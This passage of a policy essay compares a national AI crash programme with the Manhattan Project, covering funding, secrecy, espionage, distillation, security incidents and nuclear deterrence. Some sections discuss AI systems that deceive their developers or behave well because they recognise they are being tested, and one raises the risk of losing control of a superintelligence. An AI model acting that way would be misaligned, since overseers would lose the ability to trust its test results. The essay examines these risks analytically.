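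Even the bomb project had a less definite end than the comparison suggests. The Trinity test completed one technical task, but the United States then spent decades building better bombs and the aircraft and missiles to carry them. Tooze's column cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the country spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Martin and Halina put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 dollars, which is less than 1 per cent of that total.

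AI development would be even less likely to stop. Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief AI officer, compare AGI to a general-purpose technology, which is useful in many fields. In their view, a country gains most by applying AI widely, and inventing it first is only a beginning. They think the idea of a "wonder weapon" that wins merely by existing is a harmful legacy of the Manhattan Project. They could be wrong if the first AGI quickly improved itself into a superintelligence. But the most dangerous period would then begin, and a project that had cut its safety work to reach AGI would be badly prepared for it.

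### Who can pay?

The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of US output in its peak year. Levin and Maas converted this into $80 billion a year in 2020, and Chessen and Martell put it at $100 billion in 2025. US output is roughly $32 trillion in 2026, so the same share is almost $130 billion.

Private companies already spend much more than that. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft announced capital spending plans totalling about $650 billion for the year, mostly for data centres and their chips. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) quotes a projection by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh that investment in data centres and related AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 per cent of output a year.

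| Spending | Share of US output | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year, scaled to 2026 | 0.4% | about $130 billion |
| Four technology companies, plans for 2026 | about 2% | about $650 billion |
| AI infrastructure, projected average for 2025 to 2032 | 3.6% | about $1.3 trillion |

As a share of the economy, the projected build-out is nine times the Manhattan Project's peak, and it lasts eight years. Martin and Halina wrote that only a wealthy state could provide money on the Manhattan scale, and probably only during a war. They cited the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 after its cost had grown to $12 billion. Their inference was reasonable in 2019, but the companies have since proved it wrong.

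The comparison is limited because the Manhattan Project put all its money into one goal, while the companies compete with one another and use most of their data centres to serve customers. Some of their spending has nothing to do with AGI, and some of it is outside the United States. An extra $130 billion a year spent entirely on training and research would still make a large difference to any single developer. Government money could therefore still help, but the figures show that a lack of money is no longer a good reason for the government to take over.

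The private boom also undermines the original idea of a sprint, because a budget on the scale of past crash programmes would no longer put Washington far ahead of the private sector. Levin and Maas imagined a state project with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing ones, which would put it beyond the reach of any company. A government could have managed that when no laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year. If a leading company now spends $100 billion a year, ten times as much is $1 trillion, or about 3 per cent of US output. That is almost eight times the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

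A crash programme could, however, concentrate existing computing power. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that a national project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027 if it pooled American computing power and had funding on the scale of the great government programmes. That is around 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and would put the United States about two years ahead of the existing trend.

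Private spending has since passed any budget modelled on the Manhattan Project, so less of that gain would now come from the government's own money and more from pooling companies' chips. The government would have to make competing companies put their chips into one training run and stop using them to serve customers. Two years is a substantial lead if the obstacle to AGI is a lack of computing power. If the obstacle is a missing idea, the project would have produced a very expensive model and interrupted the work of everyone else who might have found that idea.

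Of the USCC's two proposals, the DX rating fits this situation better than the long contracts. The contracts would add money to a field that already has plenty, while the rating would address the shortage of advanced chips, memory and the factories that package them together. It resembles the priority for scarce materials that General Groves obtained in 1942. But a rating only means that the government's orders are filled first. Until manufacturers build more factories, every chip that goes to the national project leaves one fewer for other American buyers.

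By August 2026, advisers to Congress were discussing whether the government should own part of the AI companies as a way to share the wealth they may create, which is almost the reverse of a subsidy (Congressional Research Service, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, 2026).

### A technology that began in business

For Adam Tooze, the real difference between AI and the Manhattan Project is that AI's money comes from investors who expect a return. He calls the wartime project the ideal example of state industrial policy. It opened an era in which the government paid for science at large universities, a system that the Trump administration and Elon Musk now strongly oppose. AI came out of Silicon Valley after the Cold War, when research spending had moved from the public to the private sector. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, then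 turned to Wall Street as costs grew. Tooze argues that the danger from AI is now linked to high finance.

Outsiders have trouble trusting experts who run AI companies. Nobody could suspect Leo Szilard of protecting a company's market share when he warned about the bomb. Tooze observes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of a threat to humanity and ask for a slower pace, people immediately suspect them of wanting rules that will protect them from competitors. Their warnings may still be right, but a government that relied on them to decide whether to start a crash programme would be taking advice from companies that stood to receive the contracts.

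Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Ending the AI boom might, so officials who wanted to stop an AI project would also have to consider everyone whose savings depend on the build-out.

Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that this pressure is strong but can be resisted. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI then joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models. On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed a safety accord with President Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month. All these measures are voluntary, and Republican senators blocked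 an attempt to fast-track two safety bills. Still, it would be odd for the government to start a crash programme just as the companies it would have to pay were promising to slow down.

A national project would also change who makes the decisions. Rebecca Gibbons notes that an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. She argues that the heads of the leading AI companies have a milder version of this power, because each can decide to release a model that other people may later use to harm millions. Some supporters of a state project might think it would solve this problem by taking such decisions away from unelected businessmen.

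The comparison with nuclear weapons does not favour a single AI project under the president. Gibbons reports that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and that members of Congress have tried to limit it. A single AI project could concentrate power further, because no rival American company could make a different choice. Congress could require several people to approve each release, but it could impose the same rule on private companies without starting a race.

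### What a government could add

The best reply to these critics is that they have refuted only an overly literal version of the proposal. Its supporters can accept that AI began outside government and that companies have enough money, and still argue that a large AI effort needs some things no company can provide, however rich.

Electricity is the clearest example of where AI companies need the government's help. A company can buy chips, but it cannot rebuild the national grid or grant itself permission for a power line across several states. The US government can shorten its own approval procedures, and it owns land that could hold data centres and power stations. Chessen and Martell report that China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

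Security is another reason for government involvement. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who copies them gets the product of the whole investment. Private companies cannot be expected to hold off the best foreign intelligence services alone, though Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite government protection. The state can also let competitors share information about dangerous flaws without breaking competition law, and pay for research that has no early commercial use. Chessen and Martell suggest funding alternatives to the design behind today's leading models, partly so that the United States is not surprised if China succeeds by another route.

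They want all this in a large national programme, but they reject the Manhattan Project as its model. They worry that a secret military effort would destroy public trust. Civilian nuclear power, they write, has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with the bomb helped turn people against it. They also fear that China might win a contest to build power stations and data centres. They prefer the Apollo programme as a model. It took a similar share of national output, but civilians ran it in public, and it produced technologies and trained people for many other purposes.

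Apollo is a more open model than the Manhattan Project, but it also had a clear end point. President Kennedy's goal was to land a man on the Moon and bring him home safely, and the world could see when NASA had done it. Chessen and Martell's programme would include better schools and health care, new energy supplies, safety research and the spread of AI to small businesses. These may all be good policies, but they have no comparable end point.

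The power lines, stronger security and safety research on their list would be useful at any speed of AI development. A government could provide them while companies slowed down, and some would make a slowdown easier. Good security, for instance, reduces the fear that a rival will steal a model and catch up during a pause. These things do require the state, but that is a reason for ordinary public investment and regulation. Supporters of a crash programme still have to explain why the government should aim to reach AGI as fast as possible.

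Martin and Halina suggest that AI has more in common with the electrical grid. The grid grew piece by piece, mainly through private companies, while people argued about its form and who should control it. Governments had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale. The comparison helps explain how a useful technology spreads and what role the state plays. It is less useful for understanding the danger that worries alignment researchers, because power stations don't pursue goals of their own.

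### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

Some people who accept that racing to AGI is dangerous want a crash programme to make AI safe. In *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Politico, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond proposed a government project in which the leading AI companies would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety procedures and work together on alignment. The government would build highly secure data centres, disconnected from outside networks, where developers would have to train and test risky models. Academic researchers would get access to large models to study their inner workings.

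Hammond's proposal avoids several problems with a sprint to AGI. Companies have commercial reasons to make AI more capable, but much weaker ones to pay for safety research that would help their competitors, so public money would fill a gap. Coordination is also more valuable for safety, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful one. The project would be designed to weaken that competitive pressure.

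The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung object to the picture of alignment that the name brings with it. In *Against the Manhattan Project Framing of AI Alignment* (2026), they describe a common way of talking, in which researchers will one day "solve the alignment problem" much as the scientists at Los Alamos solved the problem of the bomb. They find five assumptions in it:

- An AI system is either aligned or not.
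- Alignment is a single, natural property that is there for scientists to discover.
- The problem is mainly scientific and technical.
- A solution is realistically achievable.
- We can define clearly what would count as a solution, and test for it.

Friederich and Dung argue that this framing is mistaken and could mislead people about the risks. The Trinity test could show whether the bomb worked, and the physics was the same whoever won the war. Tests of an AI assistant are less conclusive, because it might follow its developers' intentions in almost every conversation and then deceive them in a situation they never tested. Developers may also disagree about what it should do. If a user asks for help with something legal but harmful, no measurement can settle whether an aligned system should refuse.

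Testing is the most worrying part of the comparison. A bomb does not behave differently when observed, but a capable AI system might behave well during an evaluation because it has recognised that it is being tested. A good result would therefore be weak evidence about what it will do later. Officials who expected a single test to settle whether a system is aligned, as Trinity settled whether the bomb worked, might take such a result as proof and release the system.

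Most of what Hammond proposed does not depend on the five assumptions. Secure data centres and shared safety procedures are useful even if alignment comes in degrees and nobody ever finishes the work. Parts of safety research also have a large surface area, in Levin and Maas's sense. Many teams can search for ways to make a model misbehave, build systems that monitor AI agents, or study different parts of a model at the same time. More money would probably speed all of that up. It would help less with questions that researchers do not yet know how to divide, such as how to check the goals of a system more capable than its examiners.

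The objection applies more strongly to what the name implies. A government that announced a Manhattan Project for safety would encourage people to think that a solution was a few years and some billions of dollars away. Companies could then justify building more dangerous systems by saying that the solution would be ready in time.

Treating alignment as a technical task also leaves out the politics, where Martin and Halina see the one real similarity between AI and the Manhattan Project. The scientists built a device that worked, but they had little say over what happened next. In the Franck Report of 1945, a group of physicists in Chicago warned of an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon, but the government used it anyway. Even if an AI reliably did what its developers intended, someone would still have to decide what those intentions should be. Hammond's project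 could train thousands of safety researchers without giving them any power to delay a release. If Congress ever funds it, that power would be worth writing into the law before funding begins.

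## Secrecy in the Manhattan Project and in AI development

A crash programme for AI would probably be secret, at least in part, and its supporters could cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a democracy can keep a large technical secret. But "secrecy" covers four practices, which had very different results during the war:

- **Hiding the project**, so that outsiders do not know it exists.
- **Hiding the methods**, so that outsiders cannot repeat its results.
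- **Compartmentalisation**, which means keeping the parts of a project from one another, so that people know only what their own jobs require.
- **Blocking dissent**, so that objections from inside never reach the people who make the decisions.

### How the wartime project kept its secrets

The army hid the project by choosing remote sites and controlling information about them. Residents of Los Alamos, on a mesa in New Mexico, used a post-office box in Santa Fe as their address, and censors read their letters. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, and nearly all of them complied. That month Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington state, where the army was preparing to make plutonium. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman did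 not receive a full briefing until April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

Physicists started keeping their work secret before the army took over. In 1939 Szilard urged colleagues not to publish work on chain reactions, but a French team published anyway. By 1940 American physicists were holding back papers on fission. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that the field's leading researchers were no longer publishing in Western journals. He correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. The letter may not have mattered much, because Soviet intelligence already had British reports by then.

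Groves considered compartmentalisation the heart of security. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know they were separating uranium for a bomb. At Los Alamos, however, Oppenheimer insisted the scientists had to discuss the whole problem together, and Groves reluctantly allowed it.

The physicist Richard Feynman later described how compartmentalisation had put Oak Ridge in danger. Emilio Segrè, visiting from Los Alamos, saw workers handling uranium dissolved in water. Water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount of enriched uranium can start a chain reaction. The people running the plant did not know this, because the army had not let anyone explain it to them. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew the facts. The officers let the staff be told only after Feynman said this.

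The army also controlled how scientists could object. Szilard tried to see Truman in May 1945, but the White House sent him to James Byrnes, the future secretary of state, who was unimpressed. In July Szilard tried again with his petition to hold back the bomb. He could not publish it, so he gave it to Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, to send through official channels. It reached Groves, who held it until 1 August, after the order to use the bomb had gone out. Stimson's office filed the petition, and Truman never saw it. When Szilard tried to publish it after Hiroshima, the army classified it.

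The petition would probably not have changed Truman's decision. In June a panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, had advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. But Truman decided without knowing that dozens of the project's scientists disagreed. Rotblat's colleagues had also carried on without hearing why he had left.

### What Soviet spies learned

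Klaus Fuchs, the colleague of Peierls who had examined German research in Britain, began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1941. American officers accepted his British security clearance. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, and in June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at the laboratory, had approached the Soviets in autumn 1944 because he feared an American monopoly. The two men did not know about each other, so Soviet scientists could check one report against the other.

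The first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet project one to two years. Spying did not save more time because Soviet physicists could design a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful one of their own. They were also short of uranium, and spying could not fix that. The Americans made some of the most useful information public. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb was possible, and within days the US government published the Smyth Report, which described the main ways of making the material for one.

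When Truman told Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, Stalin had known about the project for longer than Truman had.

Oppenheimer's open discussions helped the project succeed, but they also helped the spies Fuchs and Hall. Stricter compartmentalisation might have limited what the two men could pass on. It would also have slowed the work, because theorists, explosives experts and metalworkers had to solve the plutonium bomb's problems together.

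### What an AI project could hide

Hiding a large AI project would be harder than hiding Los Alamos. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Commercial satellites can photograph them during construction, and power companies, chip suppliers, lenders and neighbours know about them. But a photograph does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

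A developer that everyone knows about can still hide its progress. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. Outsiders had been watching both companies closely but did not know what their best models could do.

The basic methods are already widely known. Chessen and Martell argue that this knowledge has spread worldwide and irreversibly since 2017, when researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's leading models. They expect that trying to restrict it would fail and would slow American progress. Companies now publish less about their latest training methods, but researchers who change jobs still remember what they learned, including which experiments failed, even if they are forbidden to take documents. According to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob*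 (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some AI developers in California closely guard their models' weights, or trained parameters. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights for free. In an interview for the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, described these releases as partly a way to win market share. Tarun Chhabra, her counterpart at Anthropic, expected the Chinese government to become uneasy about publishing such models as they get better at hacking.

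### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also lose some of a model's abilities without losing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends questions to one model and trains another on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Remler and Hayum are concerned with unauthorised use by foreign rivals, which they examine in CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They describe four ways to use a stronger model:

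1. It can write new training examples.
2. It can reveal its step-by-step reasoning for the weaker model to imitate.
3. It can remove errors and duplicates from existing data.
4. It can grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems, such as converting a large program to another language.

Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. One network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Resellers mix this traffic with ordinary customers' requests, which makes it hard to spot.

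Remler and Hayum cite an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. They compare this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used in one stage of training its R1 model, and write that each company's share would be larger "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each company only about 8 to 21 times as much. That is still a lot of text, but the amount does not show how much the companies' models improved.

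Nobody outside the companies can directly measure how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. A researcher would need to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the answers copied from American models, which would take private data and hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and science, but that could be because their developers copied American models or because they concentrated on commercially useful skills. Remler and Hayum reply that well-run companies would not put so much effort into something useless. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but not to think it explains most of China's progress.

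Chhabra told the Freeman Spogli Institute that Anthropic believed American companies were six to nine months ahead, and might be about 18 months ahead without distillation. On that estimate, distillation saves Chinese developers 9 to 12 months, close to the lower end of what Holloway thinks spying saved the Soviet bomb project. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim, and Baker thought China's talented researchers would have very capable models even without distillation.

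There is little doubt that the copying happens. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of it. US agencies later accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the American campaign against distillation as a sign of unease about China's open models and the start of a new round of technology controls. That may be right about American motives, but it does not rebut the evidence of copying.

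An AI company cannot keep the answers it sells secret, so competitors can use them to train their own models, a practice called distillation. The Manhattan Project had no equivalent problem, because nobody could learn to build a bomb by buying small pieces of its output. The company can check customers' identities and block suspicious accounts, or it can keep its best model for internal use and give up the revenue. Many American developers now hide their models' step-by-step reasoning from users. This makes distillation harder, but it also prevents independent researchers from reading the reasoning for signs of deception.

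### Keeping the parts separate

AI companies still use compartmentalisation to protect their weights. A theft of weights would be worse than Fuchs's espionage. The Soviet Union had the bomb's design by 1945 but needed four more years to produce the plutonium and build the weapon. Someone who stole a trained model could run it at once on suitable chips. They would need many more chips to serve millions of customers or train a successor, but the developer would have lost its lead in that model.

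In October 2026 a months-old security company called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral was testing the systems under a programme Anthropic runs for outside researchers. The agents got in through ordinary sales, personnel and IT software made by other companies. Cathedral said they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

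Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said the agents never reached its weights, source code or customers' conversations. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible.

If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office software and its models worked. But the messages about advanced models show that employees discuss methods in places that are less protected than the weights. A foreign intelligence service would also have had more time than Cathedral took, and would not have reported what it found.

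Suppliers were a weak point in another case in 2026. Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, but members of an online chat group gained access on its launch day. At least one of them had ties to a company working for Anthropic, according to Compare the Cloud's *Unauthorized Access to Anthropic's Mythos Security AI Triggers Investigation*. The Americans had a similar problem with Fuchs, because they relied on a partner's judgement of whom to trust.

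Compartmentalisation made Oak Ridge less safe, and it could also make AI less safe. Suppose a company asks one team to test a new model for dangerous behaviour, but does not let the testers see how another team trained it. The testers might not know that the training data included descriptions of their tests. The model could then pass because it recognised the questions, and the training team, who could have explained the result, would never see it.

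### Dissent in public

Coxon's resignation was public, nearly the opposite of the Szilard petition. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his social media posts, which said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and racing towards superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

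Nobody had to pass this warning up a chain of command, but speaking out cost Coxon his shares in the company, which he gave up to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Being heard also didn't give him control over the outcome. Amodei agreed with much of the warning but published a plan to keep building.

A government project could make such dissent much harder. Researchers with security clearances could lose their careers or face prosecution if they revealed classified information in a public warning. They might have to send their concerns through the officials whose project they were criticising, as Szilard did. A government that wants strict secrecy around its models could reduce this problem by giving researchers a protected way to reach the president or Congress directly.

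### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

When their unreleased models helped them find flaws in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that the flaws existed but withheld the methods, the exact timing of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also said there was no immediate threat to the public.

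There are good reasons to withhold such methods. A criminal or foreign government with working instructions could attack systems that their owners have not had time to replace. The delay also gives defenders time to move to newer standards without these weaknesses, and both companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. But the flaws have always existed, so other researchers can find them too. The announcement may even help them, because they now know that a search will succeed, much as Soviet physicists learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

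Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them carried less risk. Publication also let outsiders check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone could run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovered secret keys. The AES result was harder to check, because even a computer-verified proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. The public cannot check the December findings in either way.

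Partial disclosure also caused confusion. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting statements unsettled markets for a week. Bitcoin's owners, for instance, could not tell whether the discoveries affected the mathematics behind its signatures.

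### How much secrecy is worth having

The best argument for more secrecy applies to model weights and dangerous methods. A leading developer can slow down to test its models and still keep its lead only if its weights are secure. Theft and distillation can also spread a model's abilities without its protections. Baker says that developers who distil a model often do not copy its safeguards, so the result may help with tasks that the original would refuse. These reasons for strong security hold even for someone who opposes racing.

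The case against secrecy is strongest when a developer hides what its models can do or how it tests them. Outside researchers cannot find mistakes in a safety test they do not know about, and voters cannot consent to risks nobody has told them about. Chessen and Martell add that a secret, centralised project would concentrate power in a few hands, which is a problem for a democracy even if the project is run competently.

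A developer can keep information from the public and still show it to outside experts. It could keep its weights secret while letting independent testers examine the model under supervision and publish their conclusions. It could withhold the details of a cryptographic attack but show them to cryptographers who have no stake in the company. The public would still have to trust these experts, and each additional person with access could pass on secrets, as Klaus Fuchs did. That risk is worth taking for the most capable models, because a company that wants to release a product is poorly placed to be the only judge of its safety.

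### How secrecy leads to inflated estimates

Secrecy connects the Manhattan Project to the missile gap. When one side hides its work, the other has to guess, and cautious planners prepare for the worst case the evidence allows. Frisch and Peierls reasoned this way in 1940, when they argued that Germany might be building a bomb in a plant too small to notice. Soviet concealment later let American analysts imagine a large missile force in a similar way.

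Secrecy can also lead a rival to underestimate a programme. The first Soviet bomb came in 1949, but the Americans had judged mid-1953 the most probable date. However, officials who fear being caught unprepared, or who want a larger budget, have a reason to prefer higher estimates.

Governments could easily misjudge each other's progress in AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that, unlike planes or missiles, AI "escapes easy counting", and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about which of them is ahead. Rendall and colleagues warn that in a crisis, both might expect to win a war.

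Suppose the United States moves its leading AI developers into a closed national project. Chinese analysts notice, as Flerov did, that well-known researchers have stopped publishing. They also notice that the US government is taking the first chips from every factory. They cannot tell whether the project is close to superintelligence or stuck, or whether its main purpose is to defend American networks. Some of them advise Beijing to assume the worst. China starts its own closed project and stops releasing open-weight models. American analysts can no longer download and test new Chinese models, so they also have to guess, and China's secrecy looks like proof that the United States was right to race.

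Chessen and Martell want the United States to present AGI as a peaceful scientific effort and to pursue careful diplomacy with China, partly to avoid this kind of escalation. But even a limited and well-justified secret can cause alarm. A Chinese official who read the December statement would have learned that unreleased American models could find flaws in widely used cryptography and that the US government had the details, but not which systems were exposed or what else the models could do.

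## What the first country to finish would gain

If the second country to build superintelligence would be nearly as well off as the first, there would be little reason to accept the waste and danger of a race. Supporters of a race therefore assume that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it gained less from this than that assumption would suggest.

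### The atomic monopoly

AI risk researchers Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman write in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the bomb brought the United States "unparalleled international influence". Soviet behaviour shows little sign of that influence. While only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on much of eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic weapons. An airlift of food and coal eventually defeated the blockade. The bomb may have deterred Stalin from something worse, such as invading western Europe, but nobody knows whether he wanted to.

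The monopoly also failed to prevent a Soviet bomb. A preventive attack was a poor option because the American stockpile was tiny, with 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. Each bomb took a trained crew about two days to assemble. Soviet factories were spread across a vast country, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured such an attack, but the government never adopted the idea. Stalin had given the Soviet project top priority within weeks of Hiroshima, and spying had sped it up.

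The United States also tried to reach an agreement. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan based on an earlier report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. An international authority would control uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants everywhere. Baruch added a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

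The Soviet Union instead wanted to ban the bomb first and add controls later. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own work while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed with no way to check for a secret Soviet project. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin might have rejected any plan, since the American monopoly gave him a strong reason to want a bomb. Rendall and colleagues note that recent proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI face some of the same obstacles.

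The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks supporters of an AI race what they would do after winning. If the United States reached AGI a year before China, the Chinese government would then know that AGI is possible and have strong reason to hurry. Gwern suggests that the United States could use that year to hack Chinese AI projects, seek international approval for air strikes on them, license the technology to China, or simply enjoy faster economic growth until China catches up. Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once they knew that Germany had no serious rival project.

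A supporter could reply that superintelligence would be far more useful than 13 unassembled bombs. It might disable a rival's computers without killing anyone, or think of a peaceful settlement that no diplomat had considered. Gwern dismisses the idea of asking the AI for a plan, because the only workable plans may be ones the government is unwilling to carry out. This dismissal is too quick, because a much more intelligent system might find new options. But a government that races without a plan, expecting to find one later, is taking a large risk. To keep its lead permanently, the winner would probably have to take hostile action against a country with nuclear weapons.

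### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

To gain a decisive advantage over China or Russia, the United States would have to overcome their ability to destroy American cities in retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could make this possible. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he points to North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Even if AI made the American economy many times larger, North Korea could still retaliate.

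To escape that threat, an attacker would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon argues that even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success, because it would have no real tests to learn from. The defender could also deploy decoys. Another suggestion is to keep missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

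Defence would be harder still, because a country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs in by land or sea. Fearon points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. To guard against hacking, countries can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes alongside encryption. The printed codes seem sensible now that AI models have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

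AI could also help the side that is hiding. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes fake images inserted into satellite feeds and underwater drones that imitate missile submarines. It concludes that a lead in this contest may be brief and hard to assess while it lasts.

This is a good reason to doubt that a winner could ever be confident of disarming a nuclear power, and a sane leader would want to be very confident before trying. It is a weaker reason for the rival to feel safe. Countermeasures take time to build, and a country that expected to lose its deterrent within months might not wait for them. Fearon accepts that better prospects for a first strike could make a crisis more dangerous, because each side would fear that the other was about to attack.

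Fearon also questions whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat may be hard to imagine without being improbable. People before modern medicine could hardly have conceived of viruses, yet biological warfare became a real danger. The reply is fair, but not knowing what superintelligence could do weakens confident claims on both sides, including any promise that it would bring victory.

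### What follows if the advantage is real

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premise that Fearon rejects and ask what else it implies. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage.
2. Governments understand this, and they care above all about their own survival.
3. A rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it.
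4. The advantage requires very fast progress, which makes it harder to keep control of the system, and losing control of something that powerful would be catastrophic.
5. Anyone who did control it would be stronger than every institution in the United States.
6. A race would therefore endanger the security and democracy that it is supposed to protect.

The first two claims are the usual reasons for racing. Katzke and Futerman do not try to prove them, but argue that anyone who holds them should also be afraid of a race. The argument does not apply to someone who rejects the first claim because they expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, but that person also has less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman add that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

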